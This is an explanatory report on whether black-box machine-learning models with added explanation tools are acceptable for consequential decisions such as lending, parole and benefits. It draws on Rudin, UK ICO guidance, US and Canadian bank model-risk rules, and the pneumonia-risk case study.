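# Using Black-Box Models for Consequential Decisions with Added Explanation Tools: Conditions, Limits and Evidence

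## What counts as a black box, a consequential decision and an explanation

A black-box model is a computer model whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Most of these models come from machine learning, in which a program fits a formula to thousands of past cases and then applies it to new ones. Banks, employers, hospitals, public agencies and courts use them to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment, a benefit or parole. Organisations often add a second program, called a supplemental tool, to explain the finished model's results. Regulators and researchers disagree about whether that is good enough.

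For example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model uses her income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that she will repay. The bank refuses everyone whose estimate falls below a cut-off, and hers does. The model averages the results of five hundred decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions, each ending in an estimate), and no one at the bank can tell by inspecting the model why her estimate is low.

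A tool added afterwards could list the inputs that lowered her estimate. It could produce a sentence like the example Huang and Grote (2026) use in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*: the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Or it could graph the model's average estimate against income across all applicants. The sentence is most useful to her, and the graph to an auditor checking the model for unfairness. The loan officer may know something about her that is not among the model's inputs, but none of the three outputs shows how far that should change the decision.

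### Too complex, or secret

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. Some models are both. Outsiders at least know the variables and form of a complicated but open model, and can examine its parts. If a model is secret, they may be unable even to submit test cases. Many explanation tools work by feeding a model altered inputs and recording how the output changes, so they can't be used without that access.

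COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, shows how much the two senses can differ. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reads its documentation as showing that people could follow the formula if the company published it. If so, disclosure would be the remedy, whereas publishing the bank's five hundred trees would help nobody. Rudin also points out that a seller has a motive to make a simple secret model complicated, because rivals can easily reconstruct a short formula from its outputs.

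The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), until recently the UK's data protection regulator, wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Task 3* of that guidance defines a black box as any AI system whose inner workings are "opaque or inaccessible to human understanding". It classes eleven common techniques as broadly interpretable and four as broadly black boxes: neural networks, support vector machines (which draw a dividing surface between two classes in a space of many dimensions), random forests, and ensemble methods generally, which combine the results of many smaller models.

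### Why people can read a scorecard and not a forest

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can read its reasons directly. A scorecard is the plainest case. It computes

$$f(z) = \sum_j b_j z_j$$

where each $z_j$ is a fact about the case and each $b_j$ is a whole number of points. Rudin prints one with five terms, each worth plus or minus one point, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. She also prints a list of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three; for everyone else it predicts no arrest. Both look like rules of thumb, but algorithms found them in data.

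A ten-line scorecard for credit would work the same way. Suppose the bank approves applicants with at least 12 points and deducts three for a missed payment in the past year, and an applicant's total score is 10. She can calculate the score herself. She can see that she would have been approved without the missed payment, check whether she really missed it, and work out when the deduction will end. She can also see what the bank did not consider, which is hard to learn any other way.

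A single decision tree is just as easy to follow. But five hundred trees, each ten questions deep, can have 512,000 end points in total, and the applicant's estimate averages the values at one end point from each tree. Another $1,000 of income would send her down a different branch in only some of the trees, and which ones depends on her debts and everything else about her, so no single number in the forest represents the effect of income.

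Neural networks are unreadable for a similar reason. A network multiplies each input by many weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed curve to each sum and sends the results to another layer, which repeats the procedure. Even a small network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has about 12,000 weights. Anyone with the file can print them all, and every step is elementary arithmetic, but no single weight corresponds to a reason because each affects the result only in combination with thousands of others.

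Whether people can read a model depends on its size as much as its type. The ICO warns that a very deep tree or a very long rule list stops being readable, and Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Even when a model is too long to read in full, its individual decisions can be easy to explain. Rudin describes a lending model that refuses anyone who meets at least one of many conditions, such as four bad past trades, or a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. The full model might fill pages, but a refused applicant needs to see only the condition she met, which is the real reason for the refusal.

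### Which decisions are consequential

A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. UK data protection law uses the term "significant decision" for nearly the same idea. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and a video service's recommendations as something that usually does not qualify. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, defines the category by subject. It covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits, but leaves out advertising and content moderation. Bail and parole are not on the list, though decisions about a person's liberty have a legal effect.

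The UK provisions apply only where no human is meaningfully involved, and the ICO counts involvement as meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to change the result and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. Colorado's act also covers decisions made by a person if the system's output was more than a trivial factor. If a loan officer simply passes on the score, the bank is subject to both sets of rules. A proper review takes the decision outside the UK provisions, but it requires the officer to understand something about a black-box model, most likely through a supplemental explanation tool.

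### What an explanation is, and two ways it can be wrong

A supplemental tool produces a post-hoc explanation. The explanation may be local, about one prediction (why this applicant's estimate was low), or global, about the model's behaviour as a whole (how much income matters across all applicants). Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model does.

An explanation tool can lack fidelity because its outputs differ from the black box's. Suppose the tool fits a simple stand-in model that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases. As Rudin observes, the stand-in is wrong on the other 10%, and a person reading one explanation cannot tell which group that case belongs to.

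A stand-in can also reproduce a black box's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in that includes race could match the scores of a formula that does not. ProPublica's model therefore could not show whether COMPAS uses race.

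Rudin goes further and argues that no explanation can have perfect fidelity, because such an explanation would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary. This is true of explanations meant to replicate the whole model, but not of narrower claims. For example, it can be exactly true that the bank's model would have approved this applicant if her income had been $5,000 higher, and the bank can check this by rerunning the model. But such a claim does not cover how the model treats other applicants or how other changes would have affected her result.

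### Four purposes

Writers classify the uses of an explanation differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from the affected person, who may want to understand, contest or alter a decision. Huang and Grote add justifying the model as a whole, which they treat as a job for experts. *Unifying Explainable AI Methods through an Interpretation Framework*, or *GFGE* (2026), lists the questions that developers, domain experts and affected users ask about the same system, and adds that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc output automatically answers them. Most of these uses fall under four purposes.

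| Purpose | Who uses the explanation | Question in the loan case | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in the model | Developer or auditor | Does the model depend on something it should not? | Someone finds and corrects a real fault |
| Helping the person who decides | Loan officer | How far should I rely on this estimate? | The officer's decisions improve |
| Recourse | Applicant | What would I have to change? | She changes it and gets the loan |
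| Contestation | Applicant | Was the refusal wrong? | The bank reverses a wrong refusal |

The last column follows *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which treats each use of an explanation as a decision problem with an unknown state, a set of actions and a payoff. In debugging, for instance, the unknown state is the set of correct answers for new cases, the action is choosing a repaired model, and the payoff is the share of new cases that model gets right. On this view, an explanation's value is how much it raises the payoff, regardless of how convincing it looks.

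A rough explanation may be enough for finding faults, because a developer needs only a lead and can confirm it by other means. Rudin recounts how researchers noticed that their neural network for medical images was responding to the word "portable" on X-rays, which reflects the equipment used rather than the patient's condition. She opposes post-hoc tools but grants that even a black box with an explanation attached would have exposed the problem.

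The person who decides needs a more exact explanation, one that shows what the score already takes into account. COMPAS scores do not depend on the seriousness of the current offence. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. Similarly, a loan officer who hears that an applicant will start a better-paid job next month needs to know how far to adjust the estimate, and a list of the applicant's most influential inputs would not show that.

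Recourse and contestation are easy to confuse, because both end with the applicant getting her loan. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate them by what each takes for granted. Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct on the present facts, and the applicant sets about changing the facts. Contestation starts from the presumption that it may have been wrong. In their notation the bank approves when

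$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the information the bank holds about her, $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate and $\tau$ is the cut-off. By its own policy it ought to approve when $p(x) > \tau$, with her true details $x$ and the true probability of repayment $p$ for people with those details. She has a case if the two tests give different answers. She has a stronger one if she can show that she herself would have repaid, whatever is true of people like her.

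Recourse requires a change that the applicant can make. Rudin imagines a loan applicant who could qualify either by cutting her debt by $5,000 and increasing her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The bank does not know which would be easier for her, and she may not know until she tries.

The same sentence can be true and still not help her contest the decision. Suppose the bank has recorded her income wrongly. She will spot the mistake if the tool's sentence quotes the recorded income, but not if it mentions her debts instead, even though the sentence describes the model accurately. Wachter and colleagues had hoped that such statements would help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote find them an inefficient way to detect errors in data, and note that the person contesting a decision bears the burden of finding the error.

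Freiesleben and colleagues come to a similar view of other tools. In their example, an explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances. This absurd result suggests that the model is wrong about some applicants similar to her, but it doesn't give the bank sufficient reason to reverse her refusal. They would have her look for incorrect data, overriding evidence that the bank neglected, or predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models disagree about her. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) makes a similar but more modest point that a loan applicant might need to know what data the system processed, what period it covered and what risk factors the system identified before she could challenge the result.

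### The dispute

May an organisation use a black box for such decisions if it adds explanation tools? The ICO and the Turing Institute answer yes, on conditions: it must first assess the risks, be able to run the system responsibly, and have tools that explain the results well enough for the setting. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes the guidance as good practice and not as a statutory code. (The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026.)

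Rudin opposes using a black box when an interpretable model performs as well, and she tentatively proposes a rule that would forbid doing so for certain high-stakes decisions. She writes that in her own work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

Rudin's position and the ICO's are closer than they sound. Rudin's rule would allow a black box where no simpler model performed as well, and the ICO recommends interpretable techniques where they are possible and suit the application. Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts, namely how often a black box is more accurate and whether explanation tools do what the conditions for using them assume.

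Accuracy comparisons bear on the first of these. They also matter to a view Huang and Grote describe, that test results alone can justify trust in a model, however opaque it is. Even if that view is right about reliability, a good average record gives a refused applicant nothing to act on or dispute.

Whether explanation tools work depends on their purpose, so evaluating them requires several kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs can establish that a given type of explanation cannot be used to answer some questions, whatever the data. Computer tests can measure fidelity on models whose workings the researchers already know. Only experiments with people can show whether a loan officer decides better with an explanation than without one, and only studies of deployed systems can show whether organisations carry out the checks they promise. Statutes and court rulings determine what an applicant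 can require the bank to tell her.

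## The conditions official guidance sets before a black box may be used

ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2022) sets out its conditions in a chapter on choosing a model, which applies whether an organisation builds the model or buys it. The conditions cover more decisions than the UK provisions on automated decision-making do. The guidance counts a refusal as an "AI decision" whether the bank's model issues it alone or a loan officer makes it after considering the model's estimate. The conditions therefore still apply if the bank has a person sign off each refusal.

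### The questions that come first

The organisation first considers the standards and conventions of its domain. In the ICO's examples, strict standards for justifying credit decisions largely require a fully transparent system in financial services, while strict safety standards in medicine largely require extensive testing and validation.

The organisation next considers the model's potential impact. A random forest that sorts patients in an emergency department needs a much more thorough check for safety and discrimination than one that sorts applicants at a licensing agency, even though the technique is the same. The organisation then measures the performance and interpretability of its existing system, as a baseline for judging whether a more complex model is worth the extra work of explaining it.

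For consequential decisions, the type of data matters most. Where a model processes social or demographic data, including measurements of human behaviour, the ICO tells organisations to prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes, because of the risk of bias and discrimination. It is less strict about biological and physical data used only for scientific insight or to run a machine, such as in vehicle navigation. If such a model is safety-critical, accuracy, security and reliability should weigh heavily in the choice. A model that uses both types of data and directly affects people raises both sets of concerns.

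Some lenders and insurers also use unconventional data, such as readings from a phone's motion sensors or the text of social media posts. The guidance treats these as social data and requires the organisation to be able to say what each item represents. For instance, a lender that feeds GPS locations into a credit model has to record what feature of the applicant the locations are supposed to indicate.

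Credit, hiring, benefits and parole decisions all rest on facts about people's behaviour and circumstances, so the advice to avoid black boxes covers most of the decisions in which people worry about them. The advice is something like a presumption that an organisation can rebut if it has good reasons and writes them down, because the ICO also sets conditions for using black boxes in general and does not exclude social data from them.

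The last question is whether an interpretable technique would be adequate. The guidance gives rule lists and logistic regression as examples, and notes that careful data preparation can make such models more accurate. It acknowledges that the most effective systems for classifying images, recognising speech or detecting anomalies in video are likely to be opaque.

### The conditions

According to the ICO, an organisation that still wants to use a black box should meet three conditions. It should have thoroughly considered the potential impacts and risks in advance. Its team should have determined that the use case and the organisation's capacities and resources support responsible design and use. It should also have supplemental tools that give the system "a domain-appropriate level of explainability", enough to mitigate the system's risks and to give the people affected meaningful information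 about the reasons for any outcome.

For the third condition, the guidance recommends a portfolio of tools instead of a single one. The portfolio should include a picture of how the model works, a measure of how much each variable matters (in a single case and across all cases), and a way to show what would have changed a decision. But the same chapter warns that such tools are often imperfect approximations and that "it may be misleading to overly rely on supplementary tools". The organisation is supposed to pass this warning on to its staff and to the people it makes decisions about.

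If an explanation tool's output may mislead, a bank that has installed the tool has not yet shown that anyone understands the model. The ICO partly addresses this by asking organisations to show through testing that a local tool such as LIME or SHAP will inform people and not mislead them, but it does not specify what the test should be.

The organisation should also document how it decided to use a black box, how it tested the model, what it did about any bias it found, and how each new version differs from the last. These records matter to a refused applicant even if she never sees them, because without them no one can find out which version of the model the bank used to refuse her or why it chose that model over a scorecard.

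Some banks and insurers make decisions with an interpretable model and run an opaque "challenger" model beside it, trained on the same data, as a benchmark or a source of ideas. If, for example, a bank's challenger shows that missed payments predict default mainly among applicants with large debts, the bank can add that combination to its scorecard and get some of the challenger's accuracy in a form people can read. The ICO allows this if the bank documents the process and explains what the new variable represents. Once the challenger's results influence decisions, for example because loan officers see its estimates, the bank must hold it to the same explainability standards as the main model. Without this requirement, a bank could publish its scorecard while basing its decisions on the challenger.

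### What the risk assessment and the capacity consist of

The chapter does not define "organisational capacities" or give a template for the advance assessment. Data protection law supplies part of a template, and its requirements are binding although the guidance is voluntary. As ICO and The Alan Turing Institute explain, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses systematic automated evaluation of people for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 35 of the UK GDPR, the assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and list the measures against them. The organisation must review the assessment when the system changes. If a high risk remains that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before it starts.

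US bank supervisors have published much of the missing detail on capacity. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes how a large bank might test and oversee its models. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), charters and supervises national banks and later produced a framework for its examiners. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what that framework covers. The table combines these documents.

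| Item | What the organisation has to settle | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Who receives the decisions and how seriously they are affected | ICO |
| Errors | Who bears the cost of each kind of mistake | Implied by "customer and financial impact" in the OCC framework, per Morrison Foerster |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the harm | OCC framework, per Morrison Foerster |
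| Validation of explanations | Who is responsible for checking them | ICO |
| Skills and standing | Whether reviewers have the expertise, independence and influence to force a change | Federal Reserve |
| Monitoring | Whether predictions still match what happens | Federal Reserve |
| Vendor access | What the seller will disclose and let the buyer test | ICO and Federal Reserve |
| Power to stop | Who can suspend the system, and what replaces it | OCC framework, per Morrison Foerster |

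An overall error rate does not show the second item. Two models may each be wrong about 5% of applicants, but one mostly rejects people who would have repaid, which is worse for creditworthy applicants, and the other mostly approves people who default, which loses the bank more money.

Some of the other items are possible only if the vendor gives the buyer enough access. A contract may limit the buyer to fewer model runs than explanation tools require. The Federal Reserve accepts that a seller may withhold its code, data or methods, but still regards validating the product as an important part of the bank's job. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the UK regulator ICO says that organisations need evidence about a supplier's data and controls and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. This applies at least as strongly to a supplier of credit scores.

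A person assigned to stop a system must be able to do so in practice. The OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, describes a monitor with both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, and suggests that a bank might test how it would suspend a system and switch to another process. For example, a bank that has dismissed everyone who can assess a loan by hand cannot practically switch off its lending model. Many organisations may fail to meet even simpler conditions. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the ICO found human review in recruitment was often inconsistent or superficial.

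### Three cases worked through

**A consumer loan model.** The first question counts against the bank's forest of five hundred trees, because the guidance says that standards in lending largely dictate a transparent system. So does the data question, since payment history, though a conventional kind of data, is still a record of behaviour. The bank's existing scorecard is the baseline. If the forest is only slightly better, the natural course is to keep the scorecard and use the forest as a challenger.

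If the forest is much better, the bank could try to rebut the presumption. It would have to assess wrongful refusals separately from wrongful approvals, which can leave borrowers with debts they cannot repay. Some harm is reversible because a refused applicant can apply again, but she may have lost the house by then. The bank would also need a tool that gives each refused applicant her actual reasons, a named person who checks them, and a loan officer who can overrule the result. The third condition is the hardest to meet here, because every refusal needs its own explanation and the bank has warned everyone that the explanations are approximate.

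The guidance is much more favourable to a neural network that looks for tumours in hospital scans. It identifies image classification as a task where opaque methods are likely to be most effective, and it gives heavy weight to safety and performance. But the model could still be biased, for example if few of its training scans came from people like the hospital's patients. If it also uses age or smoking history, the concerns about social data apply too.

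A patient may die if the model misses a tumour, and no appeal can reverse that. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The hospital therefore needs to test the model on scans from its own machines and patients, count missed tumours and false alarms separately, and repeat the count after every update. A tool that highlights the part of the scan that influenced the result might help a radiologist decide where to look, but it would not show whether the model is right. Radiologists can read the scan themselves, so the hospital has a fallback that the bank may lack, as long as it keeps enough of them in practice.

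A public agency uses a model to score benefit claims for fraud and sends the highest-scoring claims to investigators. The model uses social data, the people affected are often poor, and the agency may have bought the model from a company that keeps it secret. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the model flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest claims. It flags 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so 86% of the flagged claims are honest.

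That does little harm if an investigator makes a discreet check. But if the agency suspends payment first, an honest claimant may fall behind on her rent and be evicted, which a later refund would not reverse. An agency following the guidance would therefore need a strong case for using a black box here. It would also have to explain its suspicion to the claimant, though it may fear that detailed reasons would help fraudsters avoid detection. The guidance still asks for meaningful information about the outcome. Purchasing is also a weak point for public bodies, and Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* reports that the regulator plans separate guidance on buying AI tools.

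### How bank supervisors treat the same problem

Bank supervisors have dealt with unreliable models for longer than data protection regulators have, and they have a different concern. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model's output. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses one customer's interest payments. This definition gives little weight to the harm to the customer, although other laws protect her.

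Outside the United States, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. The same month, the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, published *Managing Explanations*, a paper on explainability. None of the bank documents rules out a model solely because it is opaque.

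| Document | Is it binding? | How it treats opacity |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | No | Complexity raises a model's risk |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | No | Explainability is one factor in rating a use |
| Canada's E-23, from 1 May 2027 | Not a statute, but the supervisor expects compliance | One consideration in managing risk |
| Financial Stability Institute paper, 2025 | No, it is research | Acceptable in some uses if safeguards compensate |

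The April guidance replaced a text from 2011. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices.

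Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank rates a model by combining its inherent risk, which rises with complexity, and its materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much business it affects. A complex model for a large loan portfolio therefore deserves rigorous validation. Explanation tools play a small part in this validation. Where it is impractical to evaluate a model's theory, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". So a bank could validate a model by comparing it with others, without explaining any of its predictions.

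The agencies have kept "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. But they have loosened the arrangements that protected it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) shows that the 2011 text discussed separate reporting lines and reviewers' pay in detail, while under the new text the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on organisational structure. This gives smaller teams useful freedom, but it also makes it easier for the people who built a model to have their colleagues approve it.

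The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC (2026) addressed both in its November examiner framework. Following an executive order, the framework calls AI "super intelligence", a term that covers everything US law previously called artificial intelligence. According to a footnote, the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so they mostly govern a bank's forest of decision trees, even though the framework mentions credit decisions.

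The framework rates a use mainly by its consequences, how much the system may do on its own and the degree of human oversight. The OCC observes that a simple rule-based agent with authority to move money could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible reminder that risk does not depend on complexity alone. But the framework is for examiners, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

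Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to the framework within three weeks. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group complained that the framework does not address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

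The first complaint is fair about remedies. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and that banks' legal obligations are unchanged, but it leaves the solution to the bank. On the second complaint, the framework mentions boards, but only to say what they "may" do. The third has some support in the text, which says that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category and that banks need not define a separate appetite for its risks, but that boards "may" establish one. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, which is closer to the ICO's third condition than to anything in the US documents.

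The Canadian guideline is firmer. It explicitly covers AI and machine learning, applies to insurers as well as banks, and expects institutions to rate their models by risk and control the riskier ones more tightly throughout their lives. The Financial Stability Institute's paper instead proposes letting banks accept less explainability in return for better performance if they manage the risks, with tighter limits where a model determines how much capital a bank must hold. The paper argues that supervisors' existing rules on documentation and validation often require explainability implicitly, that complex AI models may be unable to meet those rules, and that current explanation tools are too inaccurate and unstable to solve the problem.

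This is a real disagreement with the ICO and the Turing Institute. If explanation tools are unreliable, the ICO's third condition ought to exclude many black boxes, whereas the Institute's paper would relax the demand for explanation and rely on other safeguards. That approach is easier to defend for a bank's internal forecasts than for loan refusals, because a refused applicant would still have no explanation to act on or dispute.

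### Who judges what is "domain-appropriate"

The organisation using the model first decides for itself whether the explanations are good enough, and its own assessment determines whether any remaining high risk obliges it to consult the regulator. A regulator or court may review the decision later, usually after someone has complained. The ICO asks that it be clear who validates explainability, but that person could be the developer who wants the model approved. Adding the Federal Reserve's idea of effective challenge would help, because it requires the reviewer to have enough independence and standing to reject the model.

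There is no agreed measure either. The ICO suggests fidelity as a suitable primary goal, without saying how much is enough or for whom. Imagine 10,000 loan applicants, of whom 9,000 are well clear of the cut-off and 1,000 are close to it. A simple stand-in model reaches the same decision as the forest for 99% of the first group and 60% of the second. Its overall agreement is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 9{,}000 + 0.60 \times 1{,}000}{10{,}000} = 95.1\%$$

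A bank could truthfully report 95% fidelity even though the stand-in model reaches the wrong decision for four in ten applicants near the cutoff, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

Even an explanation with perfect fidelity could fail the condition, because it could meet one part without meeting the other. A true sentence about her income informs the applicant but does little to reduce the risk that the model discriminates, while an auditor's graph may help reduce that risk without informing her much. The standard is flexible for a good reason, since a radiologist and a benefits claimant need different things. But if an organisation doesn't define "domain-appropriate" for its own case, the term can cover whatever the chosen tool provides. Before choosing a tool, the organisation can still write down who will use the explanation, what they must be able to do with it, and what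 test result would count as failure.

### Where the UK guidance stands now

The guidance dates from May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*). After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, the ICO marked *Explaining decisions made with AI* as under review and possibly subject to change. The notice now at the top of the chapter on choosing a model says only that the Act's data protection provisions are in force. The ICO's *Artificial intelligence* page still lists the guidance, which remains voluntary, among its detailed advice.

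The 2022 edition is partly out of date because it describes the old Article 22 rules on solely automated decisions. The Act's changes to those rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*), but the edition's advice on choosing models does not depend on those rules. The ICO consulted until 29 May 2026 on new automated-decision guidance, which will also not be binding. Inside Privacy reports that the draft tells organisations they will probably need an impact assessment and should have ways to diagnose quality problems.

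A statutory code on AI and automated decision-making may follow. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the ICO has promised one that will cover transparency and explainability. In November 2026 the ICO still described it as forthcoming. The code would be the obvious place to specify who must check an organisation's explanations and against what standard.

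## Accuracy comparisons and whether a black box is needed at all

If a scorecard could rank loan applicants as well as the forest of five hundred trees, the bank would have no reason to use the forest, and nobody would have to judge whether its explanations were good enough. Rudin thinks this is the usual situation. In her view, explanation tools always lose something, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself. She writes that on structured data with meaningful inputs (tables with columns such as age, income or number of past offences), complicated models often do no better than simple ones once someone has prepared the data well. This weakens the usual justification for accepting imperfect explanations, which is greater accuracy. The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever wants the black box.

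In her main example, the three-rule list described earlier is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The many extra factors in COMPAS can even do harm. If people make mistakes in 1% of survey entries, about 73% of surveys with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin also objects that researchers usually compare models by running several algorithms once on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The large improvements came when her team read the results, found problems in the data, corrected them and fitted the models again. The most accurate models they found were simple ones built this way.

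She suggests two ways to put the burden of proof into law. One is the ban described earlier, under which regulators could hold a seller accountable if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The other, weaker rule would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. It looks easier to enforce, because nobody would have to decide what counts as equal performance. It would also give a bank the figure it needs to justify its choice.

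### Why there may be a simple model to find

Rudin's reason for expecting simple models to do well is that there are usually many good models. Let $L^*$ be the error of the best model anyone has found for a dataset, and collect every model that is nearly as good:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon\}$$

A Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best achievable. It is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Cynthia Rudin suspects that the set is often large, because methods with very different formulas, such as random forests and neural networks, often reach similar accuracy on the same data. A large and varied set probably contains some functions that a simpler function can approximate well enough to belong to the set too.

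For example, income, rent and savings may give much the same information about whether someone can afford a loan. One model may depend mostly on income, another on rent and a third on a complicated mixture. A scorecard that uses income alone would then lose little accuracy.

The existence of many equally accurate models is a reason to look for a simple one, but it doesn't prove that one exists. The argument is most convincing where outcomes are noisy, as they are in lending, since borrowers lose jobs or fall ill after the bank has decided. With a great many cases and little noise, the data can separate the best model from slightly worse ones, and the models that remain may all be complicated. Equally accurate models can also disagree about the same applicant, which is awkward for lenders because it may give the applicant grounds to contest a refusal.

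### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described this work and reanalysed the data in their 2015 paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

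Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. But a program that learned if-then rules from the same data produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that these patients probably also noticed breathing problems sooner and got help faster. The care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule was therefore true of the data but dangerous to act on, because a hospital that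 sent asthmatic patients home for their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that made their risk low.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they did not know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. It had the same fault, but they could see it in a single weight and change that weight.

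By 2015 there was a better readable model. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve, and Caruana and colleagues used a version that also includes some pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability, $g$ converts it to a scale on which effects add up, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a graph of how the risk changes with one input, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for two inputs together. To score a patient, the model looks up one value on each graph and heat map and adds them to the baseline. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line and there are no heat maps.

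The team trained this model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model used 46 single inputs and 10 pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before), 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma graph showed the old pattern, and so did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, where the original project had missed it. The heart-rate graph showed that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had recorded every normal rate as zero.

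Nobody seems to have checked the neural networks for the asthma pattern, but Caruana and colleagues were certain that the networks had learned it, and Caruana believes they had learned the other patterns too. This inference is reasonable because the patterns were in the data, simpler models had learned at least one of them, and using them makes predictions more accurate. Any other flexible model trained on these patients would probably learn them as well. Test results would not reveal this, because asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care, so a model that treats asthma as protective scores better. This is a serious problem for the view that test results alone can justify trust in a model.

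The case is weaker evidence against explanation tools. Running the network on the same patients with and without asthma, or graphing its average output against each of the 46 inputs, would probably have exposed the problem. The GAM's advantage is that its graphs are the whole model, and a doctor who finds a bad graph can redraw it. According to Caruana, deleting asthma from the data before training would not be enough. One likely reason is that other inputs associated with asthma would then carry part of the same pattern.

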